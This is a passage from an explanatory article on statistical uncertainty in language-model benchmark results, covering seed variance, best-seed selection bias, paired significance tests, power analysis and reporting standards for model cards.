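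| Average minus two standard deviations is at least 70% | 16 | 11 | 4% |
| At most 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 9% |
| Recipe card | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

The rule in the last row is their proposal. A recipe card is an addition to a model card that states the minimum score, the number of runs (including discarded ones), the number of failures, and an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound $U$ is the failure rate at which so few failures would occur with a probability of only $\delta$, usually 10%. After $N$ runs without a failure, it is

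$$U = 1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

Five runs without a failure give an upper bound of 37% on the failure rate, and 22 are needed to get below 10%. The card labels the claim "established" if the bound is within the tolerance the developer chose beforehand. BERT-base had no failures in 59 runs, which gave a bound of 3.8% and established the claim. DeBERTa-v3-base had three failures and a bound of 11.0%, which narrowly missed the tolerance. The card also lists who chose the minimum score and the tolerance, and who accepted them for a deployment.

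A verdict from retraining applies only to the exact recipe and data used. When the researchers trained BERT-base with the same procedure on dialogues instead of questions, 20 of 29 runs failed. For the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, changes to the recipe, including a lower learning rate and longer training, reduced failures from 21% to 2%.

These failure rates shouldn't be applied to chat models. Nearly all the runs trained classifiers, often on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and each run also drew a different set of examples, which adds variation beyond an ordinary change of seed. In one experiment, Qwen3-14B wrote out answers instead, and 7 of 59 runs failed. The argument against relying on averages still applies to chat models, since Oh and colleagues found apparent collapses in preference tuning too.

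People who plan to retrain can use the recipe card to see how often they will get an unusable model. Anyone using a headline table to compare two methods' average scores still needs the averages and their standard errors. Choi and colleagues want developers to publish the score of every run, which serves both purposes.

Fifty-nine runs took less than seven minutes for BERT-base and about 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B, but most developers couldn't afford to train a large chat model even 22 times. Outsiders also can't confirm that a developer counted every run.

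### Releasing the best seed

A developer who trains with several seeds will usually want to release the best of the resulting models. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected advantage of the best run over the average depends only on the number of runs and the standard deviation:

| Runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.8 |
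| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |

If the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, the best of five runs is expected to score 1.2 points above the method's average. If a competitor trained an equally good method once, the developer with five runs would have the higher score five times in six. Choi and colleagues found two cards that describe the released model as the best of three seeds, but neither includes the scores of the other two. If other developers do the same without saying so, readers cannot correct for it.

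For a method claim, the whole 1.2 points is bias, because the next person to use the method should expect an average run. For a checkpoint claim, some of the advantage may be real, because the released model may well be better than the other runs. The rest is luck with the questions or the decoding. If half of the variance between runs reflects real differences in ability, the best of five is expected to be truly better than average by 0.6 points, and the other 0.6 should disappear on fresh questions. Choosing the seed on questions outside the reported benchmark keeps that second 0.6 out of the published score.

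The bias is also smaller if the developer chooses the run with the best average over many benchmarks. If scores on 20 benchmarks vary independently across seeds, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, choosing the best of five runs this way raises each score by only about 0.3 points on average. In practice, a good run probably does well on several related benchmarks, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

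Comparing each method's best run favors the method with more variable scores, even when every method gets the same number of seeds. In Li's corrected runs, IPO averaged 1.1 points higher than KTO, but KTO's best seed scored 0.7 points higher than IPO's best.

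## Deciding whether a small difference is real

On a fictional model card, a developer reports scores for two versions of the same 7-billion-parameter base model, one trained with a standard DPO recipe and the other with a new method. Gaps of this size between scores are common on real cards.

| Benchmark | Baseline | New method | Gap in points | Gap in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 | 79.9 | +1.5 | 20 |
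| MMLU | 65.0 | 65.3 | +0.3 | about 42 |
| IFEval | 76.2 | 77.8 | +1.6 | 9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32.3 | 33.8 | +1.5 | 3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.0 | 44.7 | +1.7 | 14 |
| Arena-Hard | 34.9 | 36.5 | +1.6 | 8 |

The new method scores higher than the baseline in every row, and the developer calls it better. That could mean that the released checkpoint is better or that the method is better in general, and the card supports the claim about the checkpoint much better than the claim about the method.

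### The assumptions

Real cards often leave open several things that the calculation depends on. Assume the following:

- The developer ran both checkpoints on the full question sets, with one sampled answer per question and the same harness, decoding settings and judge.
- The questions are independent of one another. On the two chat benchmarks, ties are rare, the win rates are raw ones, and the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models.
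- The developer trained each method once and didn't pick the best of several seeds.
- The two checkpoints differ in correctness on 12% of the GSM8K questions.
- Retraining with another seed would change a model's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point.

"The same harness" has to mean exactly the same setup, including the text of the prompt. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing a model's tokens, scored some Llama models through a chat template that inserts the current date into the system prompt. Rerunning GSM8K on a later date moved their scores by 1.3 to 1.7 points, as much as the gap on the fictional card.

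The same paper provides a check on the assumed 12%. Two training runs of its final recipe disagreed on 240 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, or 18%. Those models scored about 67%, and at that accuracy Wang's rule of thumb for the discordant share, $p(1-p)$, predicts 22%. At 79% accuracy the rule predicts 17%, and reducing that by the same proportion gives 14%. The assumed 12% is therefore slightly optimistic but not unreasonable. It is about three quarters of the rule's prediction, and applying that ratio to the other five rows gives shares between 13% and 18%.

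### Adding the variances

If only one of two models is right on 12% of GSM8K questions, that is 158 questions, and a lead of 20 means that the leader alone is right on 89 and the other model alone on 69. The paired standard error is 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap runs from −0.4 to +3.4 points. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.13.

A more lopsided split can be significant even on a tiny test. In a 20-problem example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one system solves eight problems that the other misses and misses one that the other solves, which gives a p-value of 3.9%.

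The paired error is enough for the checkpoint claim because, with one answer per question, it already includes decoding noise and, on the chat benchmarks, random changes in the judge's verdicts.

The method claim needs two more terms, one for the luck of each training run. Variances of independent errors add, so

$$SE_{\text{method}} = \sqrt{SE_{\text{checkpoint}}^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2} = \sqrt{0.95^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.7.$$

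The interval for the method's gain on GSM8K is then −1.8 to +4.8 points.

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure variation in true accuracy. Published standard deviations across seeds usually measure variation in scores on a fixed benchmark, which already includes decoding noise and some of the noise from the choice of questions. Using one in the formula counts part of the error twice. If the 1 point were a standard deviation of that kind, the correct result would be between 1.4 and 1.7.

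| Benchmark | Gap | Assumed discordant share | Standard error, checkpoint claim | Standard error, method claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.5 | 12% | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | +0.3 | 16% | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| IFEval | +1.6 | 13% | 1.55 | 2.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | +1.5 | 16% | 2.84 | 3.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +1.7 | 18% | 1.49 | 2.1 |
| Arena-Hard | +1.6 | 17% | 1.84 | 2.3 |

No gap reaches two standard errors, even for the checkpoint claim. GSM8K comes closest, with 1.6. The two claims differ most on MMLU, where 14,042 questions pin down the gap between these two checkpoints but do nothing about the luck of training. (One point may be too much for MMLU. With half a point per method, the last column would show 0.8.)

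Kirouane and Petrocheilos explain the reasoning behind the last column well. A researcher gets the spread between seeds "by doing nothing at all", so a new method's gain has to stand out from that spread, not just from zero.

Wang applied the paired test to pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If seeds changed nothing except which questions a model happens to get right, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. Fewer pairs did on HellaSwag, but more than 5% did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Two runs of the same training recipe can therefore produce significantly different checkpoints, and a model card that presented them as two methods would be wrong.

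### What it means when the intervals overlap

Two models' confidence intervals can overlap a good deal even when the difference between their scores is very unlikely to be luck, because each interval depends only on its own model's score. On GSM8K, the intervals run from 76.2 to 80.6 for the baseline and from 77.7 to 82.1 for the new method. They would be the same if the new checkpoint had solved every problem that the baseline solved, plus 20 more, and the probability of that happening by luck is about one in 500,000.

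Miller gives a less extreme example with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. They score 65.5% and 63.0% on the 5,000 questions of the MATH benchmark, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the paired interval for the difference is +1.2 to +3.8 points, well above zero.

An interval for the gap that includes zero also doesn't show that the models are equal. The GSM8K interval includes zero, but it also includes a gain of 3 points, which many users would care about. Showing that two models are practically equal requires deciding how large a difference would matter, then checking that every value in the interval is smaller than that in either direction. Only the MMLU interval comes close to meeting this standard. It runs from −0.4 to +1.0, so the checkpoints' accuracies on questions like MMLU's probably differ by no more than a point. The GPQA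 interval runs from −4.1 to +7.1, which rules out very little.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, reports that its method, VEPO, beat another method, AEPO, by 0.4 points on one measure, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to +1.1. The paper carefully concludes that VEPO is competitive with AEPO, not that it is better.

A gap that fails the test is still some evidence that the higher-scoring model is better. Suppose that, before seeing the card, a reader expects the true gap to be near zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. After seeing the GSM8K row, the reader should estimate a gap of about +0.8 points between the two checkpoints, with an 87% probability that the new one is really better. For the two methods, the estimate should be about +0.4 points, with a probability of 67%. A different prior would give different numbers. Anyone choosing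 between two free downloads of the same size can reasonably take the one with the higher score, but rebuilding a training pipeline around the new method would require better evidence.

### Six tests and six wins

A table gives chance several opportunities. If the two checkpoints were equally good and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be

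$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 26\%.$$

With the twenty rows of Ai2's card for Olmo Hybrid, it would be 64%.

With the Bonferroni correction for six rows, a p-value has to be below 0.83%, and the GSM8K gap would have to be 2.5 points instead of 1.9. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that rewrites GSM8K problems with other names and numbers. Three of Google's Gemma models lost 7 to 8 points on the rewritten problems, with p-values of 2.4%, 3.0% and 4.3%. Correcting for the number of tests raised the p-values to 43%, 44% and 59%. The drops may still be real, but three such results among many tests are not enough to show it.

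Developers need to correct for multiple comparisons if they search the table for the best row and then claim an improvement on it, but not if they chose GSM8K as the main outcome before training. The correction also makes real gains harder to detect. In Li's comparison of DPO variants, for example, ORPO's 4-point gain failed the corrected test.

No row on the fictional card passes even the uncorrected test. The better evidence of a real difference is that the new method wins all six rows. If each row were a coin toss, this would happen 1.6% of the time (1 in 64), and one method or the other would win all six 3.1% of the time.

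The coin-toss model is reasonable for the checkpoint claim because the six benchmarks contain different questions. It is weakest for the last two rows, which share a judge. If the new method produces longer answers and the judge favors them, both win rates rise. Counting those rows as one toss changes the odds to 1 in 32.

The model fails for the claim about the method because the rows are not independent. All six scores in a column come from one training run, so a lucky run could raise them all. If the rows share half of the random variation in each gap, and that variation is normally distributed, the probability of six wins by chance rises from 1 in 64 to 1 in 7. If they share all of it, the probability is 1 in 2, and six wins are no stronger evidence than one.

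Counting how many benchmarks each model wins ignores how precise each result is. In Miller's invented example, Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points. Galleon wins the third by 2.5 points, and only that difference is statistically significant.

### Averages over the rows

Averaging uses the sizes of the gaps as well as their signs. The average gap on the card is 1.4 points. For the checkpoint claim, its standard error is 0.69 points, which is the square root of the sum of the six variances, divided by six. The 95% interval is 0.0 to +2.7 points, with the lower end just above zero before rounding.

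That is the strongest evidence on the card, but it depends on a guess that the discordant shares are three quarters as large as Wang's rule implies. If they followed the rule exactly, the interval would be −0.2 to +3.0, which includes zero, so the improvement isn't established. The new checkpoint is probably a little better overall, but the table doesn't show which skills have improved.

The interval for the method claim is wider, and it includes zero under either of two assumptions about random variation between training runs. If the variation affects each benchmark separately, much of it averages out and the interval is ±1.8 points. If it moves all the benchmarks together, averaging doesn't reduce it and the interval is ±3.1 points.

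The result also depends on how the developer averages the scores. If each row gets equal weight, GPQA Diamond, with 198 questions, contributes almost half of the variance. Pooling all 17,405 questions into one test gives a gain of 96 correct answers, or 0.55 points, but MMLU then accounts for four fifths of the result. Either method is defensible if the developer picks it before looking at the scores. Trying both, or dropping GPQA because it is noisy, is another form of multiple testing.

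An average can be much more convincing when training is repeated. *The Illusion of Diversity* compares VEPO with the common method GRPO on an average of six mathematics benchmarks, using training seeds 0, 1 and 2. VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. The t-intervals for the average lead are 2.2 ± 0.4 and 2.2 ± 0.7 points, so luck in training is very unlikely to explain the gap. The intervals don't account for variation between questions, and six mathematics benchmarks can't show whether chat or instruction following improved.

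### Which rows the developer chose to show

The 1-in-64 calculation assumes that the developer ran only these six benchmarks. Suppose instead that the two checkpoints are equally good, that the developer ran more benchmarks, and that the card includes six on which the new method won.

| Benchmarks run | Probability of at least six wins by luck |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 14% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 12 | 61% |

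If two models were equally good, a developer who ran twelve benchmarks could more often than not publish a table with six wins out of six. When a card shows only the wins, the average lead between equal models is about 0.8 standard errors. With the standard errors on the fictional card, that is 1.2 points, close to the 1.4 in the table.

Nobody outside a company knows how often this happens, but developers have many benchmarks to choose from. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

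Baack and colleagues collected press releases and blog posts but excluded model cards. Announcements are probably more selective than cards, so the percentages may not apply to cards. The percentages also have innocent explanations. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out only in 2025, which gave other developers little time to adopt them, and a model built for a particular purpose needs particular tests. The study still shows that there is no standard set of benchmarks, so a missing one doesn't look odd to the reader.

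Developers also label benchmarks inconsistently. The LiveCodeBench paper describes the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases presented it that way, and others listed it under headings such as reasoning. A row's heading is therefore weak evidence of what the developer set out to improve.

Readers can compare the benchmarks on a model card with those on the developer's previous card and on competitors' cards. A developer may drop a benchmark because it has become too easy, as GPQA Diamond has for the largest models. That wouldn't explain dropping it from the card of a 7-billion-parameter model that still scores 33%.

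### How many questions would settle it

Instead of asking whether the observed gap is significant, an evaluator can work out beforehand how large a test would need to be. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest true gap worth detecting, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' chances of answering correctly. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from sampling answers to a given question, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. The two $z$ values set the error rates. A 5% false positive rate gives 1.96, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size $\delta$ gives 0.84. Without the second value, a gap of that size would be detected only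 half the time. The two values sum to about 2.8, and the square of that sum is about 7.85.

With one right-or-wrong answer per question, the large bracket is almost exactly the discordant share. If two models differ on 10% of the questions, detecting a 1-point gap takes $7.85 \times 0.10 / 0.01^2$, or about 7,800 questions. A 2-point gap takes about 2,000, because halving the gap quadruples the number. Applied to the fictional card, the formula gives these results:

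| Benchmark | Questions available | Questions needed for the card's gap | Smallest gap detectable with the available questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4,200 | 2.7 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 140,000 | 0.9 |
| IFEval | 541 | 4,000 | 4.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 5,600 | 8.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 4,900 | 4.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | 5,200 | 5.2 |

None of the benchmarks in the table has enough questions to detect the gap in its row. GSM8K would need about three times as many, and the other five at least six times as many. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. That works for 3-point gaps, but 1,000 questions are far too few to detect a 1-point gap.

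Small benchmarks also exaggerate the gaps they detect. On GPQA Diamond, assuming 16% of questions are discordant, a gap must be at least about 5.6 points to be significant. If the true difference is 1 point, any significant gap is at least five times the true size.

### When more runs stop helping

Evaluators can rarely add questions to an established benchmark, but they can have the models answer the same questions again. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps on programming problems. They had 16 models attempt the newest 100 public problems on LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3. Each solution passed or failed on LeetCode's tests. After dropping one problem with missing responses, they had 15,840 results.

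Even an unlimited number of runs would narrow the confidence interval on a single model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that benefited most, because on average 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. In Miller's textbook case, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 42%.

The returns also diminish quickly. Based on the median figures, two runs narrow the interval by about 7% compared with one, five runs by 11% and unlimited runs by 14%. Adding 34 new problems to the 99 would narrow it as much as unlimited runs. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a new, verified problem costs more than about 3.5 model responses, and that five runs are the best choice only when a problem costs more than about 70. They recommend two or three runs, mainly because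 a single run isn't enough to estimate how much of the error comes from decoding.

Five runs of 99 problems give 495 results, but treating these as independent misjudges the uncertainty, both for those 99 problems and for new problems of the same kind. GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its attempts, and the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide. The interval needed to be 18.2 points wide for new problems, but only 4.1 for the 99 problems alone. Using the correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard were too close to separate, including those among the top three models.

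These measurements come from one benchmark at a low temperature. At the higher temperatures that many developers use, answers vary more and repetition should help more. The 14% also applies to one model's score. It understates how much repetition helps when measuring the gap between two similar models, because pairing their results by problem cancels shared difficulty but not decoding noise. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 59.6% and 59.0%. If their chances of success correlated at 0.9 across problems (an assumption, since Zhou and colleagues don't give the figure), unlimited repeated runs would narrow the interval for the gap by almost half.

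In Wang's results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models have to differ by 8 points for a significant paired result when each gives one answer per problem. Averaging over many answers per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, tested on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from decoding. Averaging each run's results over five successive checkpoints raised the gap between them from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

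A developer comparing the two checkpoints on the fictional card should repeat the evaluation, probably more than two or three times. Extra runs stop helping once randomness in decoding adds little error to the difference in scores compared with the choice of questions. A few pilot runs are enough to estimate both sources of error.

### How many training runs would settle it

For a method claim, the number of training runs matters too. Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of repetitions on each side:

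$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between repetitions and $\Delta$ is the gap to detect. They apply it to repeated evaluations of coding agents, where the typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gap took 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point gap took 36.

The same formula works for seeds. With a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a 1-point difference between methods takes 16 training runs per method. Detecting a 2-point difference takes four by the formula, but about five in practice, because the formula assumes the standard deviation is known. If the standard deviation is 2 points, as Li found for KTO on GSM8K, detecting a 1-point difference takes 63 runs per method.

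Sixteen seeds reduce the error from training to 0.35 points, but they don't reduce the error from the choice of questions. Even 32 trained models evaluated on GSM8K might therefore not be enough to support a claim of a 1-point difference on mathematical word problems in general.

Using the same seeds for both methods adds no work and can reduce the number of runs needed. If a data order helps or hurts both methods, the effect cancels in the difference. With a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs, eight seeds are enough instead of 16. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the standard deviation of VEPO's lead across seeds at 1.5 billion parameters was about 0.2 points, compared with almost 0.8 if the runs had been independent. However, three pairs are too few to make the 0.2 figure reliable.

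In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) built a protocol around paired seeds and tried it on small image and text classifiers. For each of three seeds, Du trained a baseline and a variant and recorded the difference. A gain counted as significant only if a bootstrap interval lay above zero and a sign-flip test gave a p-value below 5%. The sign-flip test computes how often a mean difference as large as the observed one would arise if each seed's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

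The protocol never declared a gain significant, and with only three differences it never could have. Three differences have eight possible patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 25%. Du presents the lack of significant results as healthy caution about improvements of 0.6 to 2 points. But in one text experiment the protocol rejected an average gain of 1.03 points, even though the interval was 0.76 to 1.20 and a t-test gave a p-value of 0.3%. Du expects the protocol to detect moderate effects from five seeds on, but the smallest possible p-value with five seeds is 2/32, or 6.3%, so the test needs at least six. With fewer seeds, a t-test on the paired differences is more useful, although it assumes the differences follow a bell curve.

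### Deciding from the card alone

A reader who has only the card can work through these steps:

1. Check that the developer ran both models with the same harness, settings and judge. If one score comes from another card, a gap of a few points may have nothing to do with the models.
2. Convert the gap into questions. With one answer per question, a lead of five or fewer can't be significant.
3. Divide the gap by $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Above 2.8, the gap is very unlikely to be luck with the questions. Between 2 and 2.8 it is probably real. Below 2 the card doesn't settle the matter, though question-level results might if the models are close relatives. On the fictional card the ratios run from 0.4 to 1.3.
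4. When picking out the best of several rows, raise the lower threshold from 2 to about 2.6 for six rows and 3 for twenty.
5. Look at the whole table, including the losses, and at which benchmarks are missing compared with the developer's last card. Consistent wins on a familiar set of rows are evidence for the checkpoint even when no single row is.
6. If the claim is about a method, look for the number of training runs. With one run per method and a standard deviation of 1 point between seeds, a gap on a single benchmark below 2.8 points isn't enough, however many questions the benchmark has.

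## Reporting results so that others can compare them

Developers already have most of the information that their headline tables leave out. The evaluation harness records which questions each checkpoint got right, a configuration file holds the decoding settings, and the team knows how many models it trained before choosing one to release. With these facts, readers could do the calculations in the previous sections without guessing. Several standards now call for parts of this information, but none forces a developer to include a confidence interval in a public model card.

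### What the standards require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has the most specific wording on uncertainty. It is a standard for reporting benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Criterion 4(ii) calls for "confidence intervals (or other uncertainty measures) for performance statistics". Reporting a standard error, or a confidence interval with its level, meets the minimum requirement. For full credit, the developer must also give the number of evaluation runs and put the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

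STREAM covers many of the other details that a reader needs. Its minimum requirements include the number of questions, the model version and the name of any judge. Full credit also requires the temperature, the token limit, an example of the judge's prompt, and whether the judge scored each answer more than once. No criterion covers training seeds or the difference between two models' scores, which is understandable because STREAM is meant for assessing how dangerous one model is, not for comparing training methods.

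A more serious gap is that developers don't have to state what the interval covers. In one of STREAM's sample texts, a fictional model scores 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another sample text gives the same score a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Twice $8.2/\sqrt{10}$ is 5.2, which is half the width of the interval, so the interval seems to cover only run-to-run variation. The sample texts also imply a test of about 33 questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, an interval that also covered the choice of questions would be about ±8 points.

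The US standards agency NIST has published two relevant, non-binding documents. The first, AI 800-2, covers practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it in January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors.

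Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how the draft separates variation due to randomness in a model's answers from variation due to the choice of questions. The draft warns that the statistics may leave out other influences, such as the prompt format. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing item-level results (the score on each question) alongside averages, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

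The Princeton researchers want the draft to make repeated runs a basic requirement, rather than treat the number of attempts per question as a trade-off between cost and precision. They point out that two systems with the same average can fail in different ways, one always on the same tasks and the other unpredictably. This is a good argument when someone is deciding whether to deploy a system, since only repeated runs can show how consistent it is. The draft's position is more sensible for comparing two averages, because extra questions often reduce the error more than extra runs do.

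The second document, AI 800-3, is the report on statistical methods that distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions. NIST's February 2026 announcement of it, *New Report*, urges evaluators to state which of the two they are measuring and what they assume. AI 800-3 also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability together. This produces narrower intervals than a plain average but requires more assumptions.

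Such a model can also show where repeated runs would help. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", where the model decides whether an argument is valid. Their answers to any one question varied more on Formal Fallacies, so more runs would narrow the interval more on that task, a difference that the averages don't show.

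The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in July 2026 as guidance for third-party evaluators. The guidance is backed by ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and builds on the January draft of AI 800-2. It recommends using a power analysis to check whether a benchmark has enough questions, and choosing a number of questions and trials that balances statistical power against the budget. It does not cover how to interpret results. A summary by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, tells evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods.

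The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal requirement. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Developers document this in reports to the EU's AI Office, so they can meet the requirement without adding anything to the public model card.

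NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to submit a checklist with every paper. One question is whether the paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Under the accompanying guidelines, authors should state which source of variation the bars capture and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. Authors must answer the question, but they may answer "no" if they give a justification, and the guidelines include the cost of computing as an example. The checklist doesn't apply to model cards, even when the same team writes both the paper and the model card.

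### What developers publish

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM criteria. They chose the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers applied the criteria independently, and all three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

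OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about troubleshooting laboratory work. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. No test in its report met more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria even partially, whereas one of OpenAI's tests met 11 of 20. Whether a developer reports confidence intervals is therefore a poor guide to how well it documents the rest of an evaluation.

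These three reports are too old and too few to describe current practice, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. Among the 2026 cards discussed earlier, Ai2's card for Olmo Hybrid includes settings but no intervals, and Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes standard errors for only two rows of its summary table. The Jais 3 developers did more, reporting a standard deviation across runs for nearly every Arabic result.

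A much larger survey found that basic settings are usually missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each result came with the minimum needed to rerun it, namely the temperature, the token limit and, for tests of agents, some details of the set-up. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%.

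For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues had results from both the developer and an outside evaluator. The outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic fields on average, and the developers supplied 0.0%. The 0.0% probably reflects how results reached the database as well as what developers published. Some developers, such as Ai2, do state their settings, but a collection tool that copies scores from a table can easily miss a note below it. The finding is therefore more reliable as a description of what users can learn from these databases than as a measure of the cards themselves.

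More developers had begun to show error bars by 2026, often without explaining them. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, collected these examples:

| Organisation | What the error bars show | How clear the label is |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 95% confidence interval | Clear, though the bars are faint |
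| Google DeepMind | Standard error | Stated with the results |
| Epoch AI | Standard error | Stated in only two views of the chart |
| Anthropic | A bootstrap "within problems" | No mention of a standard error or confidence level |
| Scale AI | An unspecified ± value | Called only a "range" |

Anthropic's wording suggests that it resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed. If so, the error bars include decoding noise but not the variation from the choice of problems. This would also fit the surprisingly small standard errors that Anthropic reported for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

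Readers who mistake a standard error for a confidence interval will be overconfident, because one standard error on either side covers only about 68% of a bell curve. Suppose a chart shows two models with equally long error bars that just touch, and the errors are independent. The p-value for the difference is about 0.6% if the bars show 95% intervals, but about 16% if they show standard errors. Arawjo recommends clearly labelled 95% intervals, preferably drawn as a band that fades out towards the 99.9% interval, so that readers don't treat the end of a bar as a sharp boundary.

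### One row, before and after

The fictional card from the previous section shows how little has to change. Its GSM8K row looks like this, with the higher score in bold as on many real cards:

| Benchmark | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4 | **79.9** |

A better row would contain the number of questions, an interval for each score and an interval for the difference:

| Benchmark | Questions | Baseline | New method | Paired difference |
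|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 78.4 ± 2.2 | 79.9 ± 2.2 | +1.5 (−0.4 to +3.4) |

The remaining details fit in a note below the table:

> Ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They account for variation from the choice of questions and the sampling of answers, but not from the training seed. We trained one model with each method and released the final checkpoint. We sampled one answer per question at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens and no system prompt. The repository contains the prompts, the harness version and the result for every question.

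The second version doesn't use bold because the paired interval includes zero. A developer who wants to highlight the better result could bold it only when the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Miller proposed a simpler layout, with the number of questions in its own column and the standard error in brackets under each score. This is clearly better than a bare score, but readers still can't calculate the paired interval for the gap between two models. Miller's example table also shows how easily an error bar can be too narrow. Its invented row for MGSM has 2,500 questions and a standard error of 0.9 points, which ignores the grouping of the questions. Miller's standard error from real results, which accounted for the grouping, was 1.6 points.

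### What belongs in the note

A complete note answers several questions that a short table can't.

- Runs. The developer should give the number of evaluation runs even when it is one, and say how it combined them.
- Coverage. "95% interval" is incomplete without a list of what the interval includes. The useful candidates are other questions, new samples of the answers, new verdicts from the judge and new training runs.
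- Decoding. Anyone repeating the evaluation needs the temperature, top-p, length limit, system prompt and reasoning effort. "Default settings" is not enough, because a provider can change its defaults.
- Judge. On chat benchmarks, the card should name the exact version of the judge, link to its full prompt, and give the order in which it saw the answers. If the developer reran the judge on saved answers, the flip rate belongs here too.
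- Harness. A version number or code commit identifies the software, and a hash identifies the benchmark files. The share of answers that the extractor couldn't read is also worth including.
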